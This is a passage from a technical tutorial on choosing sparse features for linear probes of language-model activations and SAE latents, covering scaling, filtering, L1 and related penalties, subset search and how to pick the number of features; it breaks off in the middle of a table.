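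The choice can decide a comparison between methods. When both kinds of probe used the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the passage, they won on 19.6%. But when Kantamneni and colleagues also let the ordinary probes combine tokens with learned weights, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their wins had depended on a comparison with probes that used only one token. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate worked poorly, as one might expect where the coordinates are not privileged.

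The first token of a passage can cause problems for any method that includes it. In many language models, a few residual coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often the first. If a coordinate always has the value 1,000 on the first token and averages zero elsewhere, its mean is about 20 in a 50-token passage and 5 in a 200-token passage, so the mean varies with passage length. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer. Excluding the first position reduced that direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Dropping the first token is an easy precaution, but the researcher has to check whether it works for the model being studied.

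### Units and the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, where λ, the penalty strength, sets how heavily the penalty counts against fit. A candidate contributes its weight times its value to the probe's score, so the weight it needs depends on its units. A candidate with value 5 needs a weight of 0.2 to contribute 1 to the score. If the same candidate is recorded at a tenth of the size, its value is 0.5 and it needs a weight of 2, which makes its L1 penalty ten times as large and would make an L2 penalty a hundred times as large. Changing the units doesn't affect a limit on the number of non-zero weights.

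The scale of an SAE latent is partly a matter of convention. Doubling the length of its decoder direction and halving its values leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the weight that a probe needs. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1, so a latent's value is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, and an L1 penalty on raw values favours latents that account for a large part of the activations. This is a reason to keep the raw units when looking for large components of the activations, but a large latent may have little to do with the concept.

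The usual alternative is to standardise each candidate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of the original units, but it makes the penalty depend on how often a candidate is active. A latent that is 1 on a share *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.10 for a latent that fires on 1% of inputs and 0.50 for one that fires on half of them. After standardising, the rare latent's value rises by about 10 when it fires and the common latent's by 2, so raising the score by 1 takes weights of about 0.10 and 0.50. The rare latent therefore incurs about a fifth of the penalty for the same effect on the score, whereas on raw values both would need a weight of 1.

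A latent that fires on 1% of inputs can improve the predictions on only that 1%, so on raw values it will often reduce the loss by too little to outweigh the penalty. Standardising makes such narrow latents easier to select, which helps if the concept is narrow or if several specific latents together cover it.

However, standardising also lowers the penalty on rare latents that match the labels by chance. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, a latent that fires at height 1 on a single example has standard deviation 0.03. A probe can use it to correct that one example at about a sixteenth of the penalty on the common latent. Requiring a minimum number of firings before standardising is a sensible precaution.

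A third option is to record only whether each latent is active, as 0 or 1, without standardising these values. The same effect then requires the same weight however strongly or rarely the latent activates, but the probe can no longer use the strength of the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this for SAE probes and found no significant improvement in performance.

Massive activations make it risky to standardise raw residual coordinates. If a coordinate is usually 1 or −1 but reaches 1,000 on one token in a hundred, its standard deviation is about 100. Dividing by that shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.01 either side of their usual level, so to use them, a probe needs a weight 100 times as large as it would without the outliers. Removing the outlying tokens first, or dividing by a measure of spread that extremes don't affect, avoids this.

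None of these scales is correct for every purpose. A researcher can fit the probe on both raw and standardised values and compare which candidates each fit selects. If a candidate is selected under only one scaling, its selection depends on the scaling convention as well as on the network.

### Ranking candidates one at a time

Fitting a penalised probe to tens of thousands of candidates for hundreds of concepts is slow, so researchers often shortlist candidates first. Gurnee and colleagues kept the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative examples, or 50 for a method that searches for the best possible subset.

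The mean difference is easy to compute, but it favours candidates with large values. Suppose latent A fires with activation 20 on 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, while latent B fires with activation 1 on 90% of positives and no negatives. A's mean difference is 2 and B's is 0.9, so A ranks higher although B is a much better detector. Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation across equal numbers of positives and negatives gives 0.20 for A and 1.81 for B, which reverses the order.

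Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge this limitation in their own filter, which ranks SAE latents by raw mean difference. They kept the raw version because they used 1,024 latents, and they credit Kantamneni and colleagues with finding that normalising helps for fewer than 32 latents but is unnecessary for longer lists. This makes sense, because a list of 1,024 probably has room for both A and B. But if the researcher then applies an L1 penalty to the raw values, large latents regain their advantage.

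When the shortlist is very short, the ranking alone decides which candidates are selected, and a later penalty can't restore a good candidate that the ranking left out. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, picks the top one, two or five latents by comparing their mean activations on positives and negatives, then trains a probe on only those latents.

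Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, looked for latents related to labels such as the civility of public comments. They standardised the latents, ranked them by absolute mean difference, kept between 16 and 256, and fitted an L1 probe to those. Before ranking, they removed latents that never varied, latents that fired on more than 70% of the corpus, and latents whose published descriptions mentioned formatting, punctuation, code or similar topics. The last filter makes sense for civility but would be a mistake for a concept such as "Python code".

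Normalising doesn't remove every bias. Another latent that fires on 2% of positives and no negatives also has a normalised difference of 0.20, even though it is perfectly precise but very narrow, while A barely distinguishes the classes. A researcher looking for narrow parts of a concept should therefore check precision and recall before discarding low-scoring candidates.

Two other common scores are also independent of units. The F-statistic compares the variance between classes with the variance within them, so for two classes it ranks candidates by the squared difference between the class means divided by the within-class variance. Mutual information measures how much knowing a candidate's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect relationships of any shape, including some that a linear probe cannot use. For example, if positives always have middle values and negatives have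 either high or low ones, mutual information is high, but no single threshold separates the classes.

In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, mutual information took about 32 seconds, against 0.3 for the mean difference or the F-statistic, and was no more accurate. The raw mean difference and the F-statistic gave almost identical accuracy on neurons. This only weakly supports using raw differences on SAE latents, which can differ more in scale than neurons do.

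### Filtering inside the training folds

In cross-validation, a researcher divides the examples into parts called folds, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. The test is fair only if the left-out fold had no influence on the probe. Filtering candidates on the whole dataset first breaks this condition, even if the final fit uses only the training folds.

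An example with purely random candidates shows how large the error can be. With 100 examples, equal numbers of each label, and 10,000 random candidates, each candidate's correlation with the label will typically be about 0.1 in either direction, but the best 20 will average about 0.34 by chance. If the researcher picks those 20 using all the examples, their chance correlations extend to every fold. Adding the 20 candidates together, with signs that match their correlations, would classify about 93% of the "held-out" examples correctly, but only 50% of new examples.

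The solution is to repeat, within each set of training folds, every step that uses the labels. For each split, the researcher ranks the candidates on the training folds, keeps the best, fits the probe, and then applies it to the remaining fold. The means and standard deviations for standardising should also come from the training folds, although computing them on all the data usually leaks much less because they do not use the labels. Removing latents that never fire does not use the labels either. All tokens from one document should go in the same fold, since otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising a document it has already seen.

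Kantamneni and colleagues ranked latents using only their training prompts, so the ranking did not bias the final test score. Feldman and colleagues describe filtering latents before the cross-validation that sets the penalty strength, and do not mention repeating the filter for each fold. If they filtered only once, chance correlations would make useless latents look helpful in validation, and the procedure would tend to choose too weak a penalty. This would matter less than if they were claiming a level of accuracy, because they used the probe to suggest latents for later experiments, and people reviewed the suggestions first.

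### Candidates that only help together

All of these filters score candidates separately, so they can discard ones that are useful only in combination. In one layer of Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that respond to "social security" but also to many other inputs, some of them more strongly, so none reliably detects the phrase in ordinary text. Because the other inputs differ from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. A strict filter could drop one of the three in favour of a neuron that scores better alone but adds less to the sum.

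A concept made of several simpler ones has the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model would probably represent "living female soccer player" through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Each neuron would also fire on many people who don't fit the full description, so its score may be low, even though the three together would identify the group well.

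In the most extreme case, a necessary candidate has no relationship with the label. In the earlier two-coordinate example, "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (1, 1), so the first coordinate is cat + happy and the second is happy. If cats are happy as often as other subjects, the second coordinate has the same distribution with and without a cat. Its mean difference, F-statistic and mutual information are all zero in a large sample, so every filter discards it. But the probe needs it, because the first coordinate is 1 for both an unhappy cat and a happy dog, and only subtracting the second coordinate tells them apart.

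Losing the second coordinate makes the probe less accurate, but someone looking for the "cat" feature may not want it in the list, since it represents happiness. Whether the filter should keep it therefore depends on whether the aim is to predict the label or to name the units that respond to the concept. To measure how much the filter reduces accuracy, a researcher can compare a dense probe on the shortlist with one on the whole pool, using the same held-out examples. If the probe on the whole pool is clearly better, the shortlist lacks useful information that a longer list may recover.

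## How L1 and related penalties select candidates

The filters described so far score each candidate alone. A sparsity penalty selects candidates jointly, so whether it selects one depends on what the others already explain. The most common such penalty is L1, which statisticians call the lasso.

### The objective

Suppose xᵢⱼ is the value of candidate *j* on example *i*, wⱼ is the candidate's weight and b is a constant. The probe's score on the example is uᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ + b. If the label yᵢ is a number, such as a rating from 1 to 10, an L1 probe minimises half the squared error plus the penalty:

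½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − uᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

If the label is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, the logistic loss replaces the squared error:

Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(uᵢ)) − yᵢuᵢ] + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The logistic loss is low when positive examples have high scores and negative examples have low ones. The penalty normally excludes the constant b, because b reflects how common the label is rather than how much the probe relies on any candidate.

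The same value of λ can have different effects in different programs because they scale the loss differently. Some average the loss over the examples instead of summing it. With 1,000 examples, λ = 0.5 on the averaged loss is equivalent to λ = 500 on the summed loss. Others leave out the ½ in front of the loss, which halves the effect of λ.

With any λ above zero, the logistic objective has a minimum even when a probe can separate the classes perfectly, because as the weights grow, the penalty eventually rises faster than the loss falls.

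### Why a weight stays at zero

The residual is the part of the label that the probe has not yet explained. For squared loss it is rᵢ = yᵢ − uᵢ. For logistic loss it is rᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ, where pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ)) is the probability that the probe assigns to "yes". For each candidate, let

cⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼrᵢ.

If the candidates have mean zero and a common scale, cⱼ is proportional to the candidate's correlation with the residual, so for convenience we call it the correlation.

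Suppose candidate *j* has a weight of zero and we raise it to a small positive number ε. The loss falls by about εcⱼ and the penalty rises by ελ, so the change lowers their total only if cⱼ > λ. Similarly, a small negative weight lowers the total only if cⱼ < −λ. The weight therefore stays at exactly zero when |cⱼ| ≤ λ.

If the absolute correlation |cⱼ| between candidate j and the residual exceeds λ, the candidate's weight grows in magnitude. As it grows, the candidate explains more of the label and |cⱼ| falls, until it equals λ and a further small increase in the weight would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the loss. At the solution, every selected candidate has the same absolute correlation with the residual. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) derives these conditions for squared loss and extends them to a broad class of losses that includes the logistic.

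With an L2 penalty of ½λw², raising a weight from zero to ε adds only ½λε², which for small ε is much less than the saving of εcⱼ, so any candidate with even a slight correlation gets some weight. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes L2 as pushing each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, while L1 pushes all non-zero weights equally hard.

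The conditions also determine the order in which candidates enter the probe. If λ is larger than every candidate's correlation with the label, all the weights are zero. As λ falls, the candidate with the strongest correlation enters first. Each later candidate enters when its correlation with the remaining residual reaches λ, and a candidate can leave if its weight returns to zero. A candidate that mostly repeats what the selected ones explain therefore enters late, even if it predicts the label well by itself.

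The number of examples limits how many candidates L1 can select. Tibshirani proves that if the candidates' values come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique and has no more non-zero weights than there are examples. With 100 examples and 4,096 candidates, an L1 probe would select at most 100 candidates, even if the network used 500 for the concept. The uniqueness guarantee doesn't cover SAE latents because they are exactly zero on most inputs, so different sets of latents can minimize the L1-penalized loss equally well.

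### A diamond and a prior

L1 can also be written as a constraint. For each λ there is a limit *t* such that minimising the loss subject to Σⱼ |wⱼ| ≤ *t* gives the same solution. With two candidates, the weights that satisfy this constraint form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one of the two weights is zero.

Suppose the candidates are uncorrelated and scaled so that the squares of their values sum to 1, and the best weights without a penalty are 3.0 and 0.4. The loss then depends only on the distance from (3.0, 0.4). An L1 budget of 2.5 restricts the weights to a diamond. The closest point in it is the corner (2.5, 0), so the second candidate drops out. An L2 budget of 2.5 restricts the weights to a circle of that radius, where the closest point is about (2.48, 0.33), which keeps both candidates. A circle has no corners, so the closest point lies on an axis only if the unpenalised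 solution does too.

Another interpretation treats the penalty as a belief about the weights, held before seeing the data. If each weight has a Laplace distribution, with density (λ/2)exp(−λ|w|), then the negative logarithm of that density is λ|w| plus a constant. The logistic loss is also the negative logarithm of the probability of the labels, as is the squared loss if the noise is normally distributed with variance 1. Minimising the loss plus the L1 penalty therefore finds the most probable weights given the data. An L2 penalty similarly corresponds to a normal distribution.

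The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero, but a weight drawn from it is almost never exactly zero. Fitting with an L1 penalty produces zeros because it finds the single most probable set of weights. Averaging over all plausible sets would generally leave every weight non-zero. A prior that reflected the belief that most candidates are irrelevant to the concept would give each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero, which the Laplace prior does not. Such a prior is closer to an L0 penalty.

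### Four candidates under three penalties

Suppose four uncorrelated candidates, scaled as before, have unpenalised weights of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2. Because the candidates are uncorrelated, half the squared error is a constant plus one term per candidate, ½(wⱼ − βⱼ)², where wⱼ is the candidate's weight and βⱼ is its unpenalised weight. Each weight can then be found separately.

Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, derive the L1 solution by setting the derivative to zero. For a positive weight, the derivative of ½(w − β)² + λw is w − β + λ, so w = β − λ. If this is negative, the best weight is zero. With both signs included, the rule is

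w = sign(β) × max(|β| − λ, 0),

which is known as soft-thresholding.

An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss for each non-zero weight. Including a candidate at its full weight β reduces the unpenalized loss by ½β², so with a penalty of 0.5 per non-zero weight, including it lowers the total only if ½β² > 0.5, or |β| > 1. The L2 penalty ½λw² divides every weight by 1 + λ. The results below use λ = 0.5 for L1 and L2.

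| Unpenalised weight | L1 | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |

L1 and L0 select the same two candidates here, but their thresholds differ. L1 would give a candidate with an unpenalised weight of 0.8 a weight of 0.3, while L0 would set it to zero. If the candidates are uncorrelated, adjusting λ can always make both penalties select the same ones, because both remove the smallest weights first. If the candidates are correlated, there may be no such λ.

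The penalties also react differently to small changes in the data. If an unpenalised weight moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the L0 weight jumps from 0 to 1.01, while the L1 weight moves from 0.49 to 0.51. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, list three properties of an ideal penalty: it sets small weights to zero, leaves large weights nearly unchanged, and gives results that change continuously with the data. L2 lacks the first property, L1 the second and L0 the third.

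### When the candidates overlap

When candidates are correlated, their weights cannot be solved for separately, but a program can find them by repeatedly soft-thresholding one candidate at a time. For each candidate, it subtracts the other candidates' contributions from the label, calculates the candidate's correlation with the remainder, and soft-thresholds that correlation to get the new weight. It cycles through the candidates until the weights stop changing. This method is called coordinate descent, and *Data-driven configuration tuning of glmnet for balancing accuracy and computational efficiency* (2026) describes it as the one used in glmnet, an R package.

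For example, two candidates might have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and correlations of 3.0 and 2.0 with the label. With λ = 0.5, the first update sets the first weight to 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. The first candidate then explains part of what the second could have explained, so the second candidate's correlation with the remainder is 2.0 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.75, and its weight becomes 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The weights become about 2.38 and 0.31 on the next cycle and converge to about 2.33 and 0.33. By itself, the second candidate would have received a weight of 1.5.

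Each update takes little computation, and the solution for one λ is a good starting point for the next. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) reports that glmnet solved a problem with 500 examples and 100 candidates for 100 values of λ in under a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

### Shrinkage and refitting

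L1 removes some candidates and also shrinks the weights of those it keeps. In the example with four candidates, it subtracts 0.5 from each of the two remaining weights, which is 17% of the larger and 42% of the smaller. The ratio between them rises from 2.5 to about 3.6, so the probe relies more heavily on its strongest candidate than the data justify.

Shrinkage can also affect which candidates L1 selects. Fan and Lv explain that a λ chosen for good prediction tends to be small, because a large λ would shrink the important weights too much. A small λ lets in more irrelevant candidates. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example, the weights become 2.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The important weights are closer to their unpenalised values, but the third candidate has entered the probe.

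The usual remedy is to use L1 only to choose the support, and then fit a new probe on those candidates without the penalty. In the example this restores the weights of 3.0 and 1.2. A logistic probe may need a weak L2 penalty when refitting, since the selected candidates might separate the classes perfectly. Hastie and colleagues also consider a compromise:

w = γ × (L1 weight) + (1 − γ) × (refitted weight),

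where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the two weights would be 2.75 and 0.95.

Refitting cannot add a candidate that L1 left out, and it doesn't remove the bias from selecting and fitting on the same data. Filters have the same bias. Hesterberg and colleagues note that the best of ten irrelevant candidates passes a significance test at the 5% level about 40% of the time. To judge how strongly the selected candidates predict the label, the researcher should refit the probe on examples not used for selection.

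### Other penalties

Several penalties modify L1 to address one of its limitations. The table shows their effect on the same four candidates, with every penalty strength set to 0.5.

| Penalty | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 1.67 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Group lasso | 2.29 | 0.53 | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Adaptive lasso | 2.83 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAD | 3.00 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
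| MCP | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

The elastic net adds both L1 and L2 penalties to the loss:

λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ².

The elastic net adds an L2 penalty to L1 so that correlated candidates share weight. L1 alone does not determine how to divide weight between exact copies, but the L2 term favors an equal split. The solution is also unique for any λ₂ above zero. However, the elastic net requires choosing a second penalty strength, and it shrinks weights further because it soft-thresholds each weight and then divides it by 1 + λ₂. It also tends to select more candidates when they are correlated, which leaves a person with more to inspect.

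The group lasso selects or drops whole groups of candidates. For a group *g* with *p* members, it adds

λ√p × √(Σ w² over the members of *g*).

The square root has a corner only where all the weights in the group are zero, so they normally become zero together. In the table, the first and last candidates form one group and the middle two form another. The penalty keeps both groups, so even the candidate with an unpenalised weight of −0.2 stays in the probe. Keeping or dropping candidates together suits a concept that occupies several dimensions, such as the circle of hours described earlier. But the researcher has to define the groups beforehand, and a poorly chosen group brings in irrelevant candidates along with useful ones.

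The adaptive lasso reduces shrinkage by charging less for candidates that already had large weights in an earlier fit:

λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| / |w̃ⱼ|^γ,

where w̃ⱼ is the earlier weight and γ is a positive number. The table uses γ = 1 and the unpenalised weights as the earlier fit, so the threshold is 0.5/3.0 ≈ 0.17 for the first candidate and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the last. The result depends on the quality of the earlier fit. Unpenalised weights are not well defined when there are more candidates than examples, which is common with SAE latents. If the earlier fit is itself an L1 probe, any candidate with a weight of zero has an infinite penalty and can't return.

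SCAD and MCP instead make the penalty level off as a weight grows. Their names stand for smoothly clipped absolute deviation and minimax concave penalty, and both need an additional number *a* that sets where the levelling off ends. The slope of each penalty shows how hard it pushes on a weight of size *t*:

- **SCAD:** The slope is λ up to *t* = λ, then falls in a straight line, reaching zero at *t* = *a*λ.
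- **MCP:** The slope starts at λ and falls in a straight line from the beginning, also reaching zero at *t* = *a*λ.

The table uses *a* = 3.7 for SCAD, a common choice, and *a* = 2 for MCP. Neither penalty shrinks the weight of 3.0. MCP also leaves the weight of 1.2 unchanged, so it gives the same result as L0.

SCAD and MCP are not convex, so the objective can have several local minima and the solution may depend on where the algorithm starts. Fan and Lv describe a method that solves a series of L1 problems, setting each candidate's penalty from its weight in the previous round. If all the weights start at zero, the first round is ordinary L1. Unlike with the adaptive lasso, a candidate with a weight of zero still has a finite penalty of λ, so it can return in a later round.

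### Choosing the number of candidates directly

A researcher who wants five candidates can minimise the loss subject to at most *k* non-zero weights, with *k* = 5, instead of searching for a suitable λ. This is difficult because there are so many possible sets of candidates. There are about 537 million ways to choose 8 candidates from 50, and about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 from 1,024.

#### Exact search

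A cutting-plane algorithm can solve the problem without trying every support. It fits a probe on one support and uses the result to calculate a lower bound on the loss of every other support. It then tries the support with the lowest bound, calculates new bounds, and repeats. When no remaining support could beat the best one found so far, that support is provably optimal. The bounds rely on an L2 penalty, and a stronger penalty usually makes the search faster.

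The strength of an L0 penalty can be easier to interpret than λ. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) minimise the share of misclassified examples plus a penalty for each non-zero weight. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra candidate must raise training accuracy by more than one percentage point to be worth including. They also point out that L1 is guaranteed to find the sparsest solution only under restrictive conditions that real data rarely satisfy.

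Exact search does not always produce the best predictions. Hastie and colleagues simulated regressions with different ratios of signal variance to noise variance. In one setting with 70 examples, 30 moderately correlated candidates and a ratio of 0.7, L1 predicted better than exact search. With uncorrelated candidates and a ratio of 2, exact search predicted better. An exhaustive search has more chances to find supports that fit the noise, whereas L1's shrinkage partly offsets this overfitting. The compromise between L1 and refitted weights did well in both high and low noise, and Hastie and colleagues call it the overall winner.

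These were simulated regressions rather than probes, but they suggest that the best method may depend on the concept. Shrinkage is more likely to help with politeness than with the language of a text, because politeness ratings are noisier than language labels, which are usually clear.

#### Greedy selection

Greedy selection starts with no candidates, adds the one that most reduces the loss, refits the probe, and repeats until it has *k*. This is much faster than exact search, but the standard version can't remove a candidate once it has been added.

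Greedy selection can miss the best pair of candidates, as the earlier example with cats and happiness shows. Suppose the first candidate equals cat + happy, the second equals happy, and the third detects cats with 90% accuracy. If half the examples contain cats and half are happy, independently, the third candidate has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and the first has 0.71, so greedy selection starts with the third. With *k* = 2, it then can't choose the first two together. Exact search would choose them, because subtracting happy from cat + happy identifies every cat.

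Hesterberg and colleagues note that greedy selection is also unstable. A small change in the data can alter an early choice, and then all the later choices may differ.

#### Adaptive thresholding

In adaptive thresholding, Gurnee and colleagues first train a probe on many neurons with an elastic net penalty. They keep the *k* neurons with the largest absolute weights, retrain the probe on those, and repeat with a smaller *k* each time. In their experiments on model size, they used this method to go from 256 neurons to 1.

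The method produces probes of many sizes in a single run, and it fits the candidates together before discarding any. But it can't restore a discarded candidate, and ranking by absolute weight makes sense only if the candidates are on comparable scales. Two nearly identical neurons may also split the weight between them and both fall below the cutoff, although either would be useful alone.

### A comparison on Pythia models

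In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared ways of choosing *k* neurons in the seven Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the L1 method, they trained a single L1 probe and took the *k* neurons with the largest absolute weights. They did not increase λ until only *k* neurons had nonzero weights, which might have selected different neurons. For exact search, they used cutting planes with the hinge loss, an alternative to the logistic loss. They then trained a new logistic regression probe on the neurons each method chose.

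The table shows F1 on held-out data at the best layer in each case, averaged over models and features. It does not include adaptive thresholding.

| Method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

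The mean difference did best at *k* = 1 and L1 at *k* = 8. One likely reason is that the mean difference scores each neuron alone, which suits a probe that uses only one. An L1 weight measures what a neuron adds to the others, which becomes more useful as the probe grows. But the best and worst of these three methods differed by at most 0.016 at each *k* from 1 to 8.

Exact search did not always do best, partly because it chose from a shortlist of only 50 neurons, while the other methods had 1,024. It also had a one-minute limit, which it often reached, especially at larger *k*, so many of its solutions were not proven optimal. Even a proven optimum would only have been the best support for the hinge loss on the training data, with an L2 penalty that often had to be strong to speed up the search. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how an unrestricted L0 search would perform.

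The eight random neurons that scored 0.755 probably came from the shortlist of 1,024 rather than the whole layer, because Gurnee and colleagues filtered the neurons before every experiment. That shortlist contains half of a layer's 2,048 neurons in the smallest Pythia model and a sixteenth of the 16,384 in the largest. The filtering probably raised the score, and reporting the best layer for each feature raised it further. Still, the result suggests that information about many of these labels is spread over a large number of neurons.

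Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of *k*, and exact search when a guarantee is needed. They also suggest using a fast method to find promising layers and neurons, then exact search to refine and verify the choice. This advice is based on MLP neurons, and the ranking could differ for SAE latents.

The methods may have selected different neurons despite their near-equal scores. If two neurons carry almost the same information, selecting one instead of the other hardly changes F1. Large differences on individual features could also cancel out in the averages. To check whether the methods agree, a researcher would have to compare the selected neurons directly, for example by counting how many both methods selected.

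To claim that a concept is localised in particular units is to claim that those units carry it and that others could not take their place. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can miss important neurons that are redundant on the probing data, and that finding them all requires repeatedly removing the selected neurons and searching again. If a second set with no neurons in common predicts the label almost as well, the first set's accuracy is not evidence that the concept is localised there.

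## How sparse to be, and what sparsity costs in fit

With every selection method, the researcher sets either *k*, the number of candidates to keep, or λ, the penalty strength that determines *k*. A smaller *k* leaves fewer candidates to inspect but usually makes the prediction worse. How much worse depends on the concept and the candidate pool, so the researcher has to measure it.

### Performance at each number of candidates

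Researchers usually measure how sparsity affects fit by plotting held-out performance against *k*, the number of features the probe uses. For each *k* in a series such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, they select *k* features using the training examples, refit a probe on those features without the L1 penalty, and score it on held-out examples. Repeating this on several splits of the data shows how much of the curve's shape is noise.

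The curve needs reference scores from the same examples. One comes from a dense probe on the raw activations. If the candidates are SAE latents, a dense probe on all the latents is also useful. A gap between these two probes suggests that the SAE lost or distorted something, while a gap between the dense latent probe and the sparse one comes from limiting *k*. Another reference is a probe on *k* random candidates. In the comparison on Pythia models, eight random neurons had an F1 of 0.755, against 0.890 for eight neurons chosen by mean difference, so most of the 0.890 did not depend on choosing the neurons well.

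A convenient summary is the share of the dense probe's above-chance performance that the sparse probe keeps:

share kept = (sparse AUC − 0.5) / (dense AUC − 0.5).

Suppose a dense probe has an AUC of 0.95, the best single candidate has 0.80 and the best five together have 0.90. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the single candidate keeps 0.30/0.45, or 67%, of the dense probe's gain over guessing, and the five keep 0.40/0.45, or 89%. With other metrics, the score for guessing replaces 0.5. That score is zero for R², the share of a numerical label's variance that a probe explains.

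The share of a dense probe's above-chance AUC that a sparse probe keeps can mislead when both AUCs are close to 1 or close to 0.5. A sparse probe with an AUC of 0.99 keeps 98% of the above-chance performance of a dense probe with 0.999, but it ranks a negative example above a positive one ten times as often, which matters for a monitor that has to find rare cases in a large amount of text. A sparse probe with 0.53 keeps 60% of the above-chance performance of a dense probe with 0.55, but with 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.06, so neither probe is clearly better than chance.

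If one candidate matches the concept, the curve of probe performance against the number of candidates, *k*, starts high and stays flat. If the information is spread across many candidates, the curve climbs slowly. A sudden jump suggests that some candidates are useful only together. Kantamneni and colleagues plotted AUC for *k* from 1 to 512 SAE latents on their 113 datasets. AUC rose with *k* on almost all of them, usually smoothly, and increased sharply on only a few. Most curves therefore have no obvious stopping point, and the researcher has to decide how much performance to give up for a shorter list.

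They settled on *k* = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and *k* = 128 for performance. They acknowledge that they chose these settings partly by looking at test scores, which leaks a little information from the test set. It is safer to choose *k* on validation examples and use the test set once, at the end.

A good *k* for one model may be wrong for another. Gurnee and colleagues found that representations become sparser on average as models grow. Some features gain a dedicated neuron in larger models, some split into finer features, and many don't change in any regular way.

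### Rules for the penalty strength

A researcher who uses an L1 penalty can choose λ by cross-validation. This means fitting the probe at a series of λ values, averaging the held-out loss over the folds at each value, and taking the λ with the lowest average.

| λ | Candidates selected | Average held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.310 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 0.302 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 0.306 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.312 |
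| 1.6 | 2 | 0.322 |

Cross-validation selects λ = 0.2, which gives 31 candidates. The one-standard-error rule selects the largest λ whose average loss is within one standard error of the lowest. The standard error is the standard deviation of the folds' losses divided by the square root of the number of folds. If the standard error is 0.012 here, the highest loss allowed is 0.314, and the rule selects λ = 0.8, which gives 6 candidates. The reasoning is that such a small difference in loss is not good evidence for including 25 more candidates.

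However, the standard error is larger with less data. With a quarter as many examples, it would be about 0.024, and the rule would pick 2 candidates if the average losses stayed the same. A short list may therefore reflect a small dataset rather than a concept that the network stores in few places.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) doesn't need folds. For a yes-or-no label, it is

BIC = 2 × (summed logistic loss of the refitted probe) + *k* log *n*,

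where *n* is the number of examples, and the researcher picks the support with the lowest value. With 1,000 examples, log *n* is 6.9, so an extra candidate has to lower the summed loss by more than 3.45 to be worth including.

This threshold does not account for how many candidates the search considered. An irrelevant candidate passes it by chance about 0.9% of the time, so about 140 would pass in a pool of 16,384 irrelevant candidates. An extended version of BIC adds a term for the number of possible supports of each size. At its strictest setting, this raises the threshold for the first candidate from 3.45 to about 13.2. Both versions assume the examples are independent, so they are too lenient when the 1,000 examples are tokens from ten documents.

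### Why the best λ for prediction selects too much

Fan and Lv explained that, because of shrinkage, the λ that predicts best tends to select irrelevant candidates. For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 uncorrelated candidates matter, each with a true weight of 10, and that noise gives every estimated weight a standard error of 1. The table compares two values of λ for squared loss, with each candidate scaled so that its squared values sum to 1. "Error" is the expected squared difference between the probe's scores and the scores from the true weights, summed over the training examples.

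| λ | Irrelevant candidates selected | Error with L1 weights | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.94 | 52 | 61 | 295 |
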